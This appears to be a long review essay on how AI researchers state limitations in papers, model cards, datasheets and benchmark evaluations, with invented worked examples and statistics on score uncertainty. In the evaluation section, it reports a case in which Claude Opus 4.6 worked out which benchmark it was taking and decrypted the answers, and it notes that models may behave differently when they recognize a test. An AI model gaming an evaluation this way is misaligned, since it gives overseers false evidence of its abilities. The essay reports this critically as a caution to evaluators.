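The full set of activities takes close to two hours, or longer for a paper with many limitations. Authors first spend about 15 minutes on the sources of limitations. They note constraints they couldn't avoid, such as too little computing power, then things that went wrong, then decisions they made themselves. The tool gives them a list of common decision points, from how they formulated the problem to which metrics they chose. The list includes the composition of the research team, which participants suggested adding. This makes the tool similar to the positionality statements used in qualitative research.

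Authors then read through seven types of limitation. When Smith and colleagues tried showing the types first, participants stuck too closely to the examples.

| Type | What authors ask themselves |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How well do our formal problem, method and results match the real problem that motivated us? |
| Generalizability | In what other settings would the results hold? |
| Robustness | Would small changes to our assumptions or metrics change the results? |
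| Reproducibility | Could other researchers repeat the study? |
| Resource requirements | What computing power or equipment does the method need? |
| Value tensions | What did we give up, such as interpretability, to gain something else? |
| Vulnerability to mistakes and misuse | What happens if people misread the results or abuse the method? |

*Recognizing* takes about half an hour. Authors list every limitation they can think of on a worksheet and record its type and source. *Exploring* takes about ten minutes for each limitation. Authors write down what they could have done instead, with the advantages and drawbacks. They also note what different readers need to know, including reviewers, practitioners and the people a resulting system would affect. This activity draws on *Limited by our limitations* (2019), a four-step guide from medical education. In it, Ross and Bibler Zaidi ask authors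 to describe a limitation, explain what it implies, offer alternatives and report any steps they took to reduce it. They say too many authors stop after the description. *Articulating*, the last activity, takes about 25 minutes. Authors turn the worksheet into a draft, giving priority to the limitations that most affect the validity of their findings.

In one of the worksheet's worked examples, a team pays online workers to label social media comments as toxic or not. The labels are subjective, and the site's users might disagree with them. The team could have asked those users instead. Readers need to know that the team's claims hold only for the workers' idea of toxicity.

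This example comes close to going beyond the research method, because it makes clear that particular people did the judging, but its remedy is only more labels from different people. Nobody in the example asks a user what it was like to receive the comments. This omission follows from the definition Smith and colleagues give of a limitation, which is a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. They advise authors to discuss wider effects on society in a separate statement. The question about fidelity comes closest to what Widder wants, since authors who answer it honestly may find that their formal problem has little to do with the real one. Authors using the tool also consider what affected people need to know, whereas Widder would want them to consider what those people already know. They could use an extra column on the worksheet to list who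 knows something about the problem that their method can't show.

All four final users agreed that they felt better prepared to write about their limitations than they would have been without the tool. They came from the developers' institutions or were close collaborators, and Smith and colleagues did not test whether the resulting sections were better or whether readers understood the papers more accurately. Several interviewees wished they had thought about limitations sooner, because they would have designed their studies differently. Helping researchers consider limitations earlier may be more useful than helping them write a better limitations section.

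### What changed when conferences required it

As far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2022, no major machine learning venue required a limitations section. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, had introduced statements on broader impacts in 2020 and a checklist in 2021 that encouraged authors to discuss limitations. Two leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, then made the section mandatory, EMNLP in late 2022 and ACL in 2023. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system they share, adopted the rule that December.

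Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, examined 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to divide each section into short units and label each one, and they revised the list of labels by hand as new kinds of limitation appeared. They compared the model's labels with those of human annotators on 150 papers. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.644 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it barely changed when the model was counted as another annotator. The model's labels are therefore about as dependable as a person's, though people often disagreed.

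The mandate led nearly all authors to include a limitations section. Before it, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The figure was 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and had reached 100% by EMNLP 2025. Across all the conferences with a mandate, Thaeprasit and colleagues found only 95 papers without the required section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere.

The sections are short, with a median of 139 words in 2025. The average section at EMNLP that year mentioned three different types of limitation, up from about two in 2020. That leaves fewer than 50 words for each type, even if the section contains nothing else, and it is difficult to write a Reflection in Lingard's sense in 50 words. The section also usually comes after the conclusion in these papers, so a hurried reader may stop before reaching it. Widder's complaint about side tracks at conferences applies fairly well to this placement.

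About 30% of limitations sections mentioned a limit of scope in 2020, and over 65% did in 2025. The fastest-growing kind is the warning that findings may not hold for models larger than those tested. A team with more money could remove that limit by running the same experiment on a larger model, without changing how the research question is framed. Papers with no author from a large company mentioned scope more often than papers written entirely inside such companies (63.6% against 56.6%). Differences in budget may explain this gap, but the study did not test the cause.

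The rise in scope limitations doesn't prove that the mandate changed what authors disclose. Large language models spread through the field at about the same time and gave everyone a new reason to worry about scale. The comparison is also uneven, because authors in 2025 had to write a limitations section, while the few who wrote one in 2020 chose to and probably had more to say about their methods. The researchers make no causal claim.

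In 2025, 90 papers included the required limitations section but stated no limitation outright. A typical one might say that expanding beyond two datasets "remains an area for future exploration" and leave readers to work out that the study covered only two. Thaeprasit and colleagues also found that authors often follow a limitation with a promise of future work, a pattern the researchers call a "soft landing". When the statement after a limitation was not another limitation, it concerned future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% when the researchers shuffled the order at random. They also found a "preemptive buffer", in which authors report strong results just before they admit a weakness.

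These patterns resemble Lingard's Dismissal, but the order of statements doesn't show that authors meant to play anything down. Lingard's own example of a good Reflection goes straight from a limitation to a suggestion for future interviews. The study also covers only what authors chose to disclose in one section, which the researchers describe as "what is said rather than what is true". It can't show how many limitations authors left out, or whether the ones they included changed how anyone read a paper.

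Between 2020 and 2022, authors became much more likely to acknowledge which languages their work left out, a smaller trend that may be the most interesting one for Widder's purposes. Thaeprasit and colleagues think it probably reflects calls for authors to name the languages they study and growing awareness of the field's bias towards English. If so, a specific request that reviewers could easily check changed what people wrote, and some of the change came before any conference made the section compulsory. A general instruction to acknowledge the limits of quantification would be much harder to check, and authors could satisfy it with one stock sentence.

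### An invented example: missed clinic appointments

Suppose a team trains a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments at a clinic. On 2,000 past records the model is correct 85% of the time. The team might begin with limits within the frame:

> We tested the model on 2,000 past appointments at one clinic, and it predicted 1,700 of them (85%) correctly. Patients missed 360 of these appointments, so predicting that everyone would come would have been right 82% of the time. The model identified 150 of the 360 missed appointments and wrongly flagged 90 patients who came. The records predate the clinic's text-message reminders. Only 60 of the appointments involved an interpreter, too few to tell whether the model does worse for those patients.

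This passage changes how good the model looks. The model beats a rule that requires no data by three percentage points, and it misses 210 of the 360 people it is supposed to find. Sampling error makes the 85% uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. More and newer records would settle most of the questions the passage leaves open.

The team could then turn to the limits of the frame:

> The records show who missed an appointment, but not why. They also reflect only the clinic's point of view, so if a patient rings to cancel and nobody answers, the clinic records a missed appointment. We did not interview patients. Receptionists told us that callers often give up on Monday mornings, and the local patients' forum has collected accounts of trying to cancel. We advise clinics to consult both the receptionists and the forum before acting on the predictions. We also advise against double-booking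 the slots of flagged patients, because some may have missed earlier appointments through the clinic's fault.

Two million records would not help here, because they would have the same entry for a patient who forgot and one who spent 20 minutes on hold. The clinic could usefully add a menu of reasons, but a manager who wrote it without ever having thought about the telephone line would be unlikely to include "I couldn't get through". The team learned about the line by talking to receptionists.

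The team could have quickly written "Quantitative data cannot capture the full patient experience," but that is true of every model trained on medical records, so readers would learn nothing about this one. In the longer passage, the team names a particular gap, identifies people who can help fill it, and changes what a clinic should do with the predictions. This last feature suggests a test for telling a serious acknowledgement from a token one. If readers would act in exactly the same way without the passage, it is a token. The discussion question in the assignment that Raman and colleagues described would fail this test, because the exercise went on unchanged.

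A reviewer might well ask why the team didn't interview patients. Whether it needed to depends on what it claims. The team can leave the interviews to others, and say so, if it claims only that the records allow somewhat better predictions than guesswork. But if it claims that the model will help clinics reduce missed appointments, it needs to know why patients miss them, since a reminder won't help someone who can't get through to cancel. Stating the limit is then not enough, and the team must either find out the reasons or make a smaller claim.

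Length is a practical obstacle, since the second passage alone would fill about two-thirds of a typical limitations section in a natural language processing paper. The team would have more freedom in a talk, where it could invite a receptionist or a member of the patients' forum to speak, pay them for their time, and let the audience question them directly.

### Whether machines can find what authors leave out

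Authors may omit a limitation because they haven't noticed it or because they don't want to disclose it. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) cites an analysis of NeurIPS 2023 papers in which 73% of the weaknesses that reviewers identified were missing from the authors' limitations sections. Several research groups have therefore tried using language models to supply the missing limitations.

In *BAGELS*, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of limitations from ACL, NeurIPS and biomedical papers. For 2,802 of the NeurIPS papers, they added weaknesses from public peer reviews. On average, they found about eight limitations in a paper and ten in its reviews. They then gave models the papers without the limitations sections and asked them to write the missing limitations. Another model compared each generated limitation with every limitation on the reference list. The main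 score, coverage, is the share of limitations on the reference list with at least one match, so a model that matches 9 of 18 scores 50%.

GPT-3.5 covered 76.6% of the limitations that ACL authors had stated. This doesn't show whether the model can find limitations that authors omit. Models also tend to produce generic limitations, such as a small sample or doubtful generalizability, which match many papers because many authors state the same ones. The test on NeurIPS papers was harder because its reference list included the reviewers' points. GPT-4o mini covered 45.7% of that list, and 61.8% when it could consult passages from other papers.

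In a follow-up with 2,700 NeurIPS papers, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) gave copies of a model separate roles (*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*). One looked for flaws in the method, another wrote as a peer reviewer, and another read the cited literature. With GPT-4o mini, this raised coverage from 49.4% to 64.9%. The researchers also point out that any reference list is incomplete. When a generated limitation matches nothing on the list, the score can't show whether it is a mistake or a real flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

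*Tree-of-Concerns* comes closest to testing only for limitations that papers omit. It gathered 1,905 limitations of 414 papers from reviewers and from later papers that criticized them, and removed any that the criticized papers had already acknowledged. Its system uses five "skeptics", copies of a model that each look for one kind of problem (scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness). Each skeptic must support a concern with a quotation from the paper. An "advocate" then defends the paper, the skeptic revises or withdraws the concern, and a final review checks the remaining concerns. With ten concerns per paper, the system found 36.1% of the omitted limitations, and 40.3% of its concerns matched one of them. With a plain request to the model, the figures were 18.6% and 14.4%.

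So models can find some of what authors leave out, but in this test they missed most of it. The systems in these studies are older than the best models available at the end of 2026, and the scores will probably rise. Better models won't by themselves extend the search to limits of the frame, because the task definitions largely exclude them. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o detected about half of the flaws planted in papers, against 86% for people. It defines a limitation as something that researchers could fix through concrete steps and that rests on the established practices of the field. A limit such as "The records do not show why" meets neither condition very well. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, one of the advocate's standard defences is that a concern is out of scope, and a defender would say the same about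 a limit of the frame.

The best evidence on what machines add to human criticism comes from the natural sciences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The study covered more than omitted limitations. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.2, which was limited to five points per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine and so included more minor ones. About 26% of the problems that AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

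But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Their reviews also showed less knowledge of the conventions of particular subfields. Sandra Harding's argument about objectivity gives a reason to worry about the overlap, since reviewers who share an assumption can't catch it in each other's work. Kim and colleagues report that the AAAI conference has already run AI reviews on all 22,977 main-track submissions for 2026. If most authors and reviewers consult a few similar models, authors may address the same set of flaws more thoroughly and the rest no better than before.

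A current model could probably write that appointment records show who stayed away but not why, since social scientists have made that point about many kinds of record. It could not report what happens with this clinic's telephone line on Monday mornings unless somebody had written it down. Authors could reasonably let a model draft the limits within the frame, then check the draft themselves and use the time saved to talk to the receptionists.

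## Stating limits in model and dataset documentation

Many AI models that developers download have no research paper, and so no limitations section. They may come with a model card instead, and datasets may come with a similar document called a datasheet. Widder treats model cards as a leading example of ethics work that earns respect by resembling engineering. Whether model cards have to work that way depends on what the forms have room for and what people write in them.

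### What a model card has room for

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. The developers fill it in, mostly from their own records and tests. Its intended readers include engineers choosing a model, regulators and people the model affects. The last column below is a judgement about which sections could include a limit of the frame, a distinction Mitchell and colleagues do not draw.

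| Section | What developers enter | Main evidence | Room for a limit of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, licence, contact address | Their own records | Little |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Their judgement | A good deal |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Earlier research and known failures | Some, if they explain why they left a factor out |
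| Metrics | Measures of performance and reasons for choosing them | Their judgement | Some, since a measure can favour one party |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and reasons for choosing them | Dataset documentation | Some, if they explain what the labels mean |
| Training data | The same, as far as they can disclose it | Dataset documentation | Some, for the same reason |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Tests | Hardly any |
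| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, who might suffer them | Their judgement, outside review, work with a community | A good deal |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as untested groups | Anything relevant | A good deal |

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. They note that the card doesn't cover race or skin type, which they could test with suitable labels. They also warn, in one line, against using the model to detect emotion. The people who labelled the photographs judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt, so more photographs labelled the same way would not help.

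The ethics section of the same card is much less detailed. It says only that the faces belong to public figures and that the team added no new information about them. It leaves out how shop assistants might feel if their employer used the model to check that they were smiling.

The section on metrics can show whose interests a measure serves. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system, whose operators may care most about missed intruders, while the people being watched may care more about false alarms. They advise developers to report both error rates and explain which one they prioritized.

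They also acknowledge that systematic errors of this kind have usually come to light only after release, when people who had suffered from them described what happened. Yet the card's most direct way to collect such accounts is an email address for feedback.

### A common set of questions

Mitchell and colleagues wrote several years before Widder, but their stated aim offers a reply to him. They wanted to standardize reporting so that people could compare models from any institution on ethical grounds as well as on performance, and so that policymakers would know what to ask. A common form sets the subjects to be covered, which each developer would otherwise choose for itself. A patients' organization can then ask a hospital supplier and a university laboratory the same question about untested groups, and see when one of them has left the answer blank.

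This is a good reply to any concern that has a heading, but Widder worries that a concern without one may look even less relevant than before. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a further concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubt that standardization could prevent misleading cards in the near future. They recommend using cards alongside outside audits and better ways for users to give feedback. They come close to a humble technical practice by pointing readers to sources of knowledge beyond the card.

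### Datasheets, from first plans to maintenance

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators read seven groups of questions before collecting any data, then answer each group when they reach the stage of work it covers. The answers help other people decide whether to use the data, and the questions should also make the creators think.

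The invented clinic from the discussion of research papers, which wanted to predict missed appointments, can illustrate all seven groups:

- **Motivation** covers who created the dataset, why, and who paid. If the finance office paid because empty slots cost money, readers learn whose problem the data describe.
- **Composition** covers what each record represents and what is missing from it. The team could explain that there are no reasons for absence because the booking software has nowhere to enter them.
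- **Collection** covers who gathered the data, what they earned, and whether the patients knew, agreed and could later withdraw.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling** covers what the team changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using datasheets to explain how a team filled gaps. If the team replaced every missing travel distance with the commonest one, later users need to know which distances are guesses.
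- **Uses** covers suitable and unsuitable tasks. A warning against fining patients on the basis of these records would belong here.
- **Distribution** covers who may have the data and on what terms.
- **Maintenance** covers who corrects errors and whether outsiders can add anything. Patients might use this route to dispute an entry.

Gebru and colleagues say a datasheet can't demonstrate construct validity (how far a score or label is evidence about the thing it supposedly measures), though it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it. For example, an honest account of how the clinic's software decides that a patient "missed" an appointment could reveal that the label is poor evidence of what it supposedly records.

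Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large technology companies. An early draft had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, which the teams tended to avoid, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions to the relevant stages of the work. Consent, for example, now comes up with data collection. Limits of the frame probably need the same treatment. A busy team can skip a final section on what numbers leave out, but would find it harder to skip a question about what a label leaves out while describing that label.

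Model cards put ethics and caveats at the end. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, suggest that this position and the vague heading may be why developers write so little about ethics. They collected 43 ethical requirements, largely from published guidelines, and looked for them in ten real cards. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results. Developers mostly overlooked fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

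### What developers fill in

The first large count of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined 32,111 cards from October 2022 on Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing models. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but a section on limitations in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most popular models, 39.0% had a limitations section. The omissions may reflect difficulty as well as lack of interest, since Hugging Face's own user research had identified limitations and uses as the hardest sections to write.

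Developers who wrote about limitations most often discussed the data (30.1% of limitations sections) or the model (27.2%), for instance the longest text it could accept. Disclaimers, such as a warning that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool, appeared in 11.6% of the sections overall but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models. A disclaimer may protect the developer from blame without explaining what the model gets wrong.

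Cards have become more common since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found one for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined, with a median length of 238 words. They also found that as developers adapt existing models into new ones, the cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A warning from the original developers may therefore never reach someone who downloads a version several steps removed.

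Popular models have fuller documentation, but much of it is vague. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In January 2026, 498 of them had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. These fields often contained general warnings that would fit nearly any language model, such as that it "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developers had tested the model or when it failed. Developers also seldom disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs, for example by supplying training text, so users can't tell where a model's behavior came from.

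Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on which topics they covered and in how much depth. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in detail. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so they lack the common form that Mitchell and colleagues hoped for. Mamirov and colleagues propose a scoring scheme to encourage one. The scheme gives heavy weight to safety tests but has no item for limitations in general. The nearest item, out-of-scope uses, is worth 3% of the total.

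Together, these studies don't establish a trend, because they sampled different models and measured different things. For example, Liang and colleagues searched for sections by keyword, while Mamirov and colleagues judged how much detail each card gave. In each study, though, developers found it easier to describe how they built a model than what it can't do.

They also complicate Widder's criticism. In the 2022 data, evaluation sections were even rarer than limitations sections, at 15.4%. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, later sorted 48 long cards for popular models under a template based on the original. The field for intersectional results, which would hold findings like those of Gender Shades, was empty in 44 of them. Ethical considerations were missing from only 13 and caveats from three. Some of these models may have had no obvious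 groups to compare. Even so, measurements of harm to different groups can hardly crowd out other concerns on cards that have no such measurements. If cards give engineering too much authority, the technical description that fills most of them is a likelier cause.

### Cards that software writes

One engineer in Widder's interviews wanted to automate his organization's cards. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation for datasheets because it would defeat their aim of making creators reflect. But automation works for quantities that a computer already records. In the 2022 data, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had apparently written 542 automatically.

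Language models can now draft a whole card. Toma and colleagues built MCGenie, a system that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the files that accompany an AI model, such as code, configuration files and any research paper. Gemini fills in a standard template, cites a file for each piece of information, and writes "Insufficient information" where the files contain nothing relevant. The researchers removed the existing cards for 48 models and had MCGenie write new ones. The new text averaged 0.9 for similarity in meaning to the developers' own, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. A jury of language models also checked each section against the files it cited. It found 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct and one to three faulty sections in each of the rest.

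The similarity score overstates how well MCGenie states limits, because some of the closest matches were in fields that were empty or nearly empty in both versions. Agreement was lower for caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing data, all of which require interpretation. MCGenie left the caveats blank in 12 cards, compared with three of the developers' own. A blank at least doesn't mislead, and developers can see from it where a person needs to write something.

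A companion tool, MCTidy, is meant only to rearrange existing cards under standard headings. It kept a median of 93.8% of the information, but the losses included developers' reasons for their decisions and subjective remarks such as "You may love or hate it". It also invented text, most often about ethics and intended users. In several cards it listed users such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators, although the original named few or none of these groups. Toma and colleagues regard such additions as easy to correct, but an uncorrected list could lead a reader to think that the developers had considered how teachers would use the model.

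*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 2,541 cases that each link a research paper to its code repository and its Hugging Face page. To produce reference cards, three small language models drafted each entry from all of these sources, and a larger model checked and merged the drafts. The systems under test received only the paper. Other language models graded the systems' cards from 1 to 5, and a separate measure gave the share of the reference card's fields that each system filled. The best system averaged 4.55 for the quality of its model cards and filled 79% of the fields. Across all systems, the average share filled was above 70% for fields such as model details but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance.

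Zhang and colleagues compared the three drafting models and found unusually close agreement on ethical considerations. They attribute most of this agreement to a lack of evidence, because the models produced similar placeholder text when the sources contained nothing on the subject. A reader who saw the same cautious paragraph on many cards might reasonably mistake it for a consensus among developers.

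Better models will make fewer mistakes in these tests, but a card can't score higher for including a limit that nobody has written down. In MetaGAI, the reference card contains only what the models found in published sources. MCGenie's jury checks whether the files support a statement, so a true remark that the developers heard from users but never recorded would count as unsupported. Code and test scores also leave out which tasks the team considered and rejected, who objected to the project, and what the data labellers thought of their instructions. Software could sensibly fill in versions, settings and test results, while the developers ask other people about the rest. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

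### Recording decisions and power

Dataset documentation leaves out some information about the workers who label the data. For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) did fieldwork at two data-processing companies and interviewed 34 people, nearly all of them data workers. They found that many of the discretionary decisions behind image datasets go unrecorded. They propose reflexive documentation, in which people also record how their own positions, routines and working relations shaped the data. They want it to expose power structures, such as who gives instructions and who has to follow them.

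The field's habits discourage dataset creators from stating limits. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, found that creators of computer vision datasets value efficiency at the expense of care, and impartiality at the expense of positionality, meaning openness about where they themselves stand. A creator who believes a good dataset shows no trace of its makers will see little reason to describe them.

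Suppose a client asks a company to label photographs of faces with one of seven emotions. The workers think that many of the faces show no clear emotion and ask for an eighth option, "unclear". The client refuses because it wants an emotion assigned to every photograph. An ordinary datasheet might report the seven categories, the workers' hourly pay, and 90% agreement between them. A reflexive datasheet would also report that the workers asked for another option and the client refused. Readers would then know that some of the agreement may come from the instructions, and that the people who looked at the faces most closely doubted the categories.

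The Lamarr Institute, a German centre for AI research, says in its summary of this work that nobody can understand the assumptions built into a dataset if the context of labelling stays hidden. But the example also shows why such records are rare. Workers who embarrass the paying client may lose the contract. Gebru and colleagues warn that even an ordinary datasheet can expose its publisher to legal risk. A reflexive record would probably need to give workers a way to contribute without going through their managers.

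Gebru has since joined Miceli in research on the authority of data workers' own knowledge. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues observe that workers' voices are largely absent even from research about them. Treating workers as a source of knowledge about the data, rather than only listing them under "collection", brings documentation closer to what Widder wants.

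### Whether documentation changes what readers do

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Liang and colleagues. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. The new cards were associated with a moderate rise in downloads.

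Other studies show only correlations. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. Good documentation may attract users, but developers with many users also have more reason to write it. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, the number of safety and governance terms in a card had practically no relation to downloads. That number depended much more on which company had made the model. So users may well be drawn to a card that helps them get started, without paying much attention to its warnings.

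Downloads are a poor measure of whether a stated limit has worked. A good warning may lower the count, because someone who wants to detect emotions should decide against downloading the smile detector after reading its card. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anamaria Crisan and others in which interactive cards helped people understand how a model behaves. Understanding is a better measure than downloads, but people can understand a warning and still ignore it. A more direct test would be to follow teams as they choose a model and record whether a warning leads them to pick a different one, add a human check, or call the people the card lists as knowing more.

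## Stating what an evaluation can and cannot show

The test results on a model card come from evaluations, which are systematic checks of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so that people can compare models. Readers often see a benchmark score in a headline or a ranking, without the paper it came from, including its limitations section. An evaluator who wants people to know what a score can't show therefore has to state the most important limits in the claim itself.

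### From an idea to a decision

Suppose a school reads that a model scored 95% on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems, and buys a tutoring program built on that model. Several of the limits below come from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which uses GSM8K as a worked example.

| Step | In the example | Limit that enters here |
|---|---|---|
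| Phenomenon | Mathematical reasoning | Someone chose to study this and not, say, patience with a confused child |
| Definition | Solving problems in several steps with basic arithmetic | Other people define reasoning differently |
| Tasks | Short word problems, each with one right answer | They also test reading, and they leave out explaining a mistake |
| Sample | The particular problems that the writers produced | Other problems might be harder, and the model may have met these in training |
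| Score | Share of final answers that match the key | A lucky guess earns full marks, and a blank earns the same as a wrong answer unless the scoring rewards abstention |
| Interpretation | "The model can reason mathematically" | The claim covers much more than the tasks do |
| Use | The school buys the tutor | The score contains no information about pupils |

An evaluator can reduce the limits at the sample and the score with more measurement of the same kind, by writing more new problems and checking the working as well as the final answer. But however many word problems the evaluator adds, the school will not learn whether a child who gets stuck feels able to ask again. That is a limit of the frame, and the school could learn a good deal about it by letting a few classes try the program for two weeks and then talking to the pupils.

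The steps in between are harder to classify. An evaluator can narrow the definition until nearly everyone accepts it, for instance by claiming to measure only skill at "grade-school word problems", but the result may then no longer interest the people who wanted to know about reasoning.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about what it supposedly measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Validity depends on every step from defining the trait to interpreting the score, so an evaluator can't establish it just by scoring the answers more carefully. Establishing validity also wouldn't address all of Widder's concerns, because a test could measure arithmetic reasoning perfectly and still draw attention away from what teachers know about how children learn.

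### Two models and 400 questions

Suppose model A answers 320 of 400 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 332 (83%). Both scores would probably have come out a little differently on another 400 questions of the same kind. The standard error estimates how much a score varies in this way. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, the formula is:

SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For model A this gives √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. For model B it gives about 1.9 points. If the evaluator treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

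SE of the difference = √(0.020² + 0.0188²) ≈ 0.0274

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 points plus or minus 5.4 (1.96 standard errors), so the results are compatible with anything from a 2.4-point lead for A to an 8.4-point lead for B. If the two percentages stayed the same, the evaluator would need nearly 1,300 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

This calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Hard questions tend to defeat both models and easy ones defeat neither, and such questions say nothing about which model is better. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can separate them. Suppose both models were right on 312 questions and both were wrong on 60. B alone was right on 20, and A alone on 8. The difference is still 12 questions, or 3 points, but the standard error now depends mainly on the 28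 disagreements:

SE of the paired difference = √(20 + 8 − 12² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.0131

The interval shrinks to plus or minus 2.6 points, so B's lead is between 0.4 and 5.6 points, and the evaluator can reasonably say that B is better on questions like these. Pairing helps less when the models disagree more often. If B alone had been right on 40 questions and A alone on 28, the interval would be plus or minus 4.0 points and would include zero again. If the models' mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 121 questions, and pairing would not narrow the interval.

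A reader who sees only 80% and 83% can't tell these cases apart. Evaluators can solve this with little extra work by publishing each model's result on each question.

The simple formula can also make a score look too certain. Suppose the 400 questions cover 100 short texts, with four questions about each, and a model gets all four right or all four wrong depending on whether it interprets the text correctly. The test then effectively has only 100 questions, so A's standard error doubles to 4 points.

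### What no interval covers

The interval describes how much the scores would vary if someone drew another 400 questions at random from the same supply. It leaves out several other reasons why the comparison might mislead:

- The questions may not represent the work that people want the model to do.
- The answer key may contain mistakes.
- The result may depend on wording. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically.
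- One of the models may have seen the questions, or the answers, before.
- A model may behave differently because it recognizes the test.
- The questions may measure something other than what their title promises.
- A real difference of three points may not matter to anyone.

The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, but its answers have spread to papers, blog posts and code repositories that a model may come across while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In a confidence interval calculation, these would count as ordinary correct answers.

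Small gaps between scores are especially hard to interpret when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score about the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. On saturated benchmarks, a different prompt may move a score by as much as the gap between two models.

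More testing can address some of the uncertainty that a confidence interval leaves out. An evaluator can reword the questions, correct the answer key or write new problems, then run the test again. But more testing can't show whether a three-point gain matters to a teacher, so the evaluator has to ask one.

### What benchmark papers leave unstated

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark creators justify what they claim to measure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. After reading those, 29 experts kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, one expert coded the definitions, tasks, scoring and claims using a detailed set of questions. On 46 papers that experts coded twice, agreement averaged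 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". So only about four in ten of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Benchmark creators also often used whatever questions were easy to get, a practice called convenience sampling. They chose all the questions this way in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

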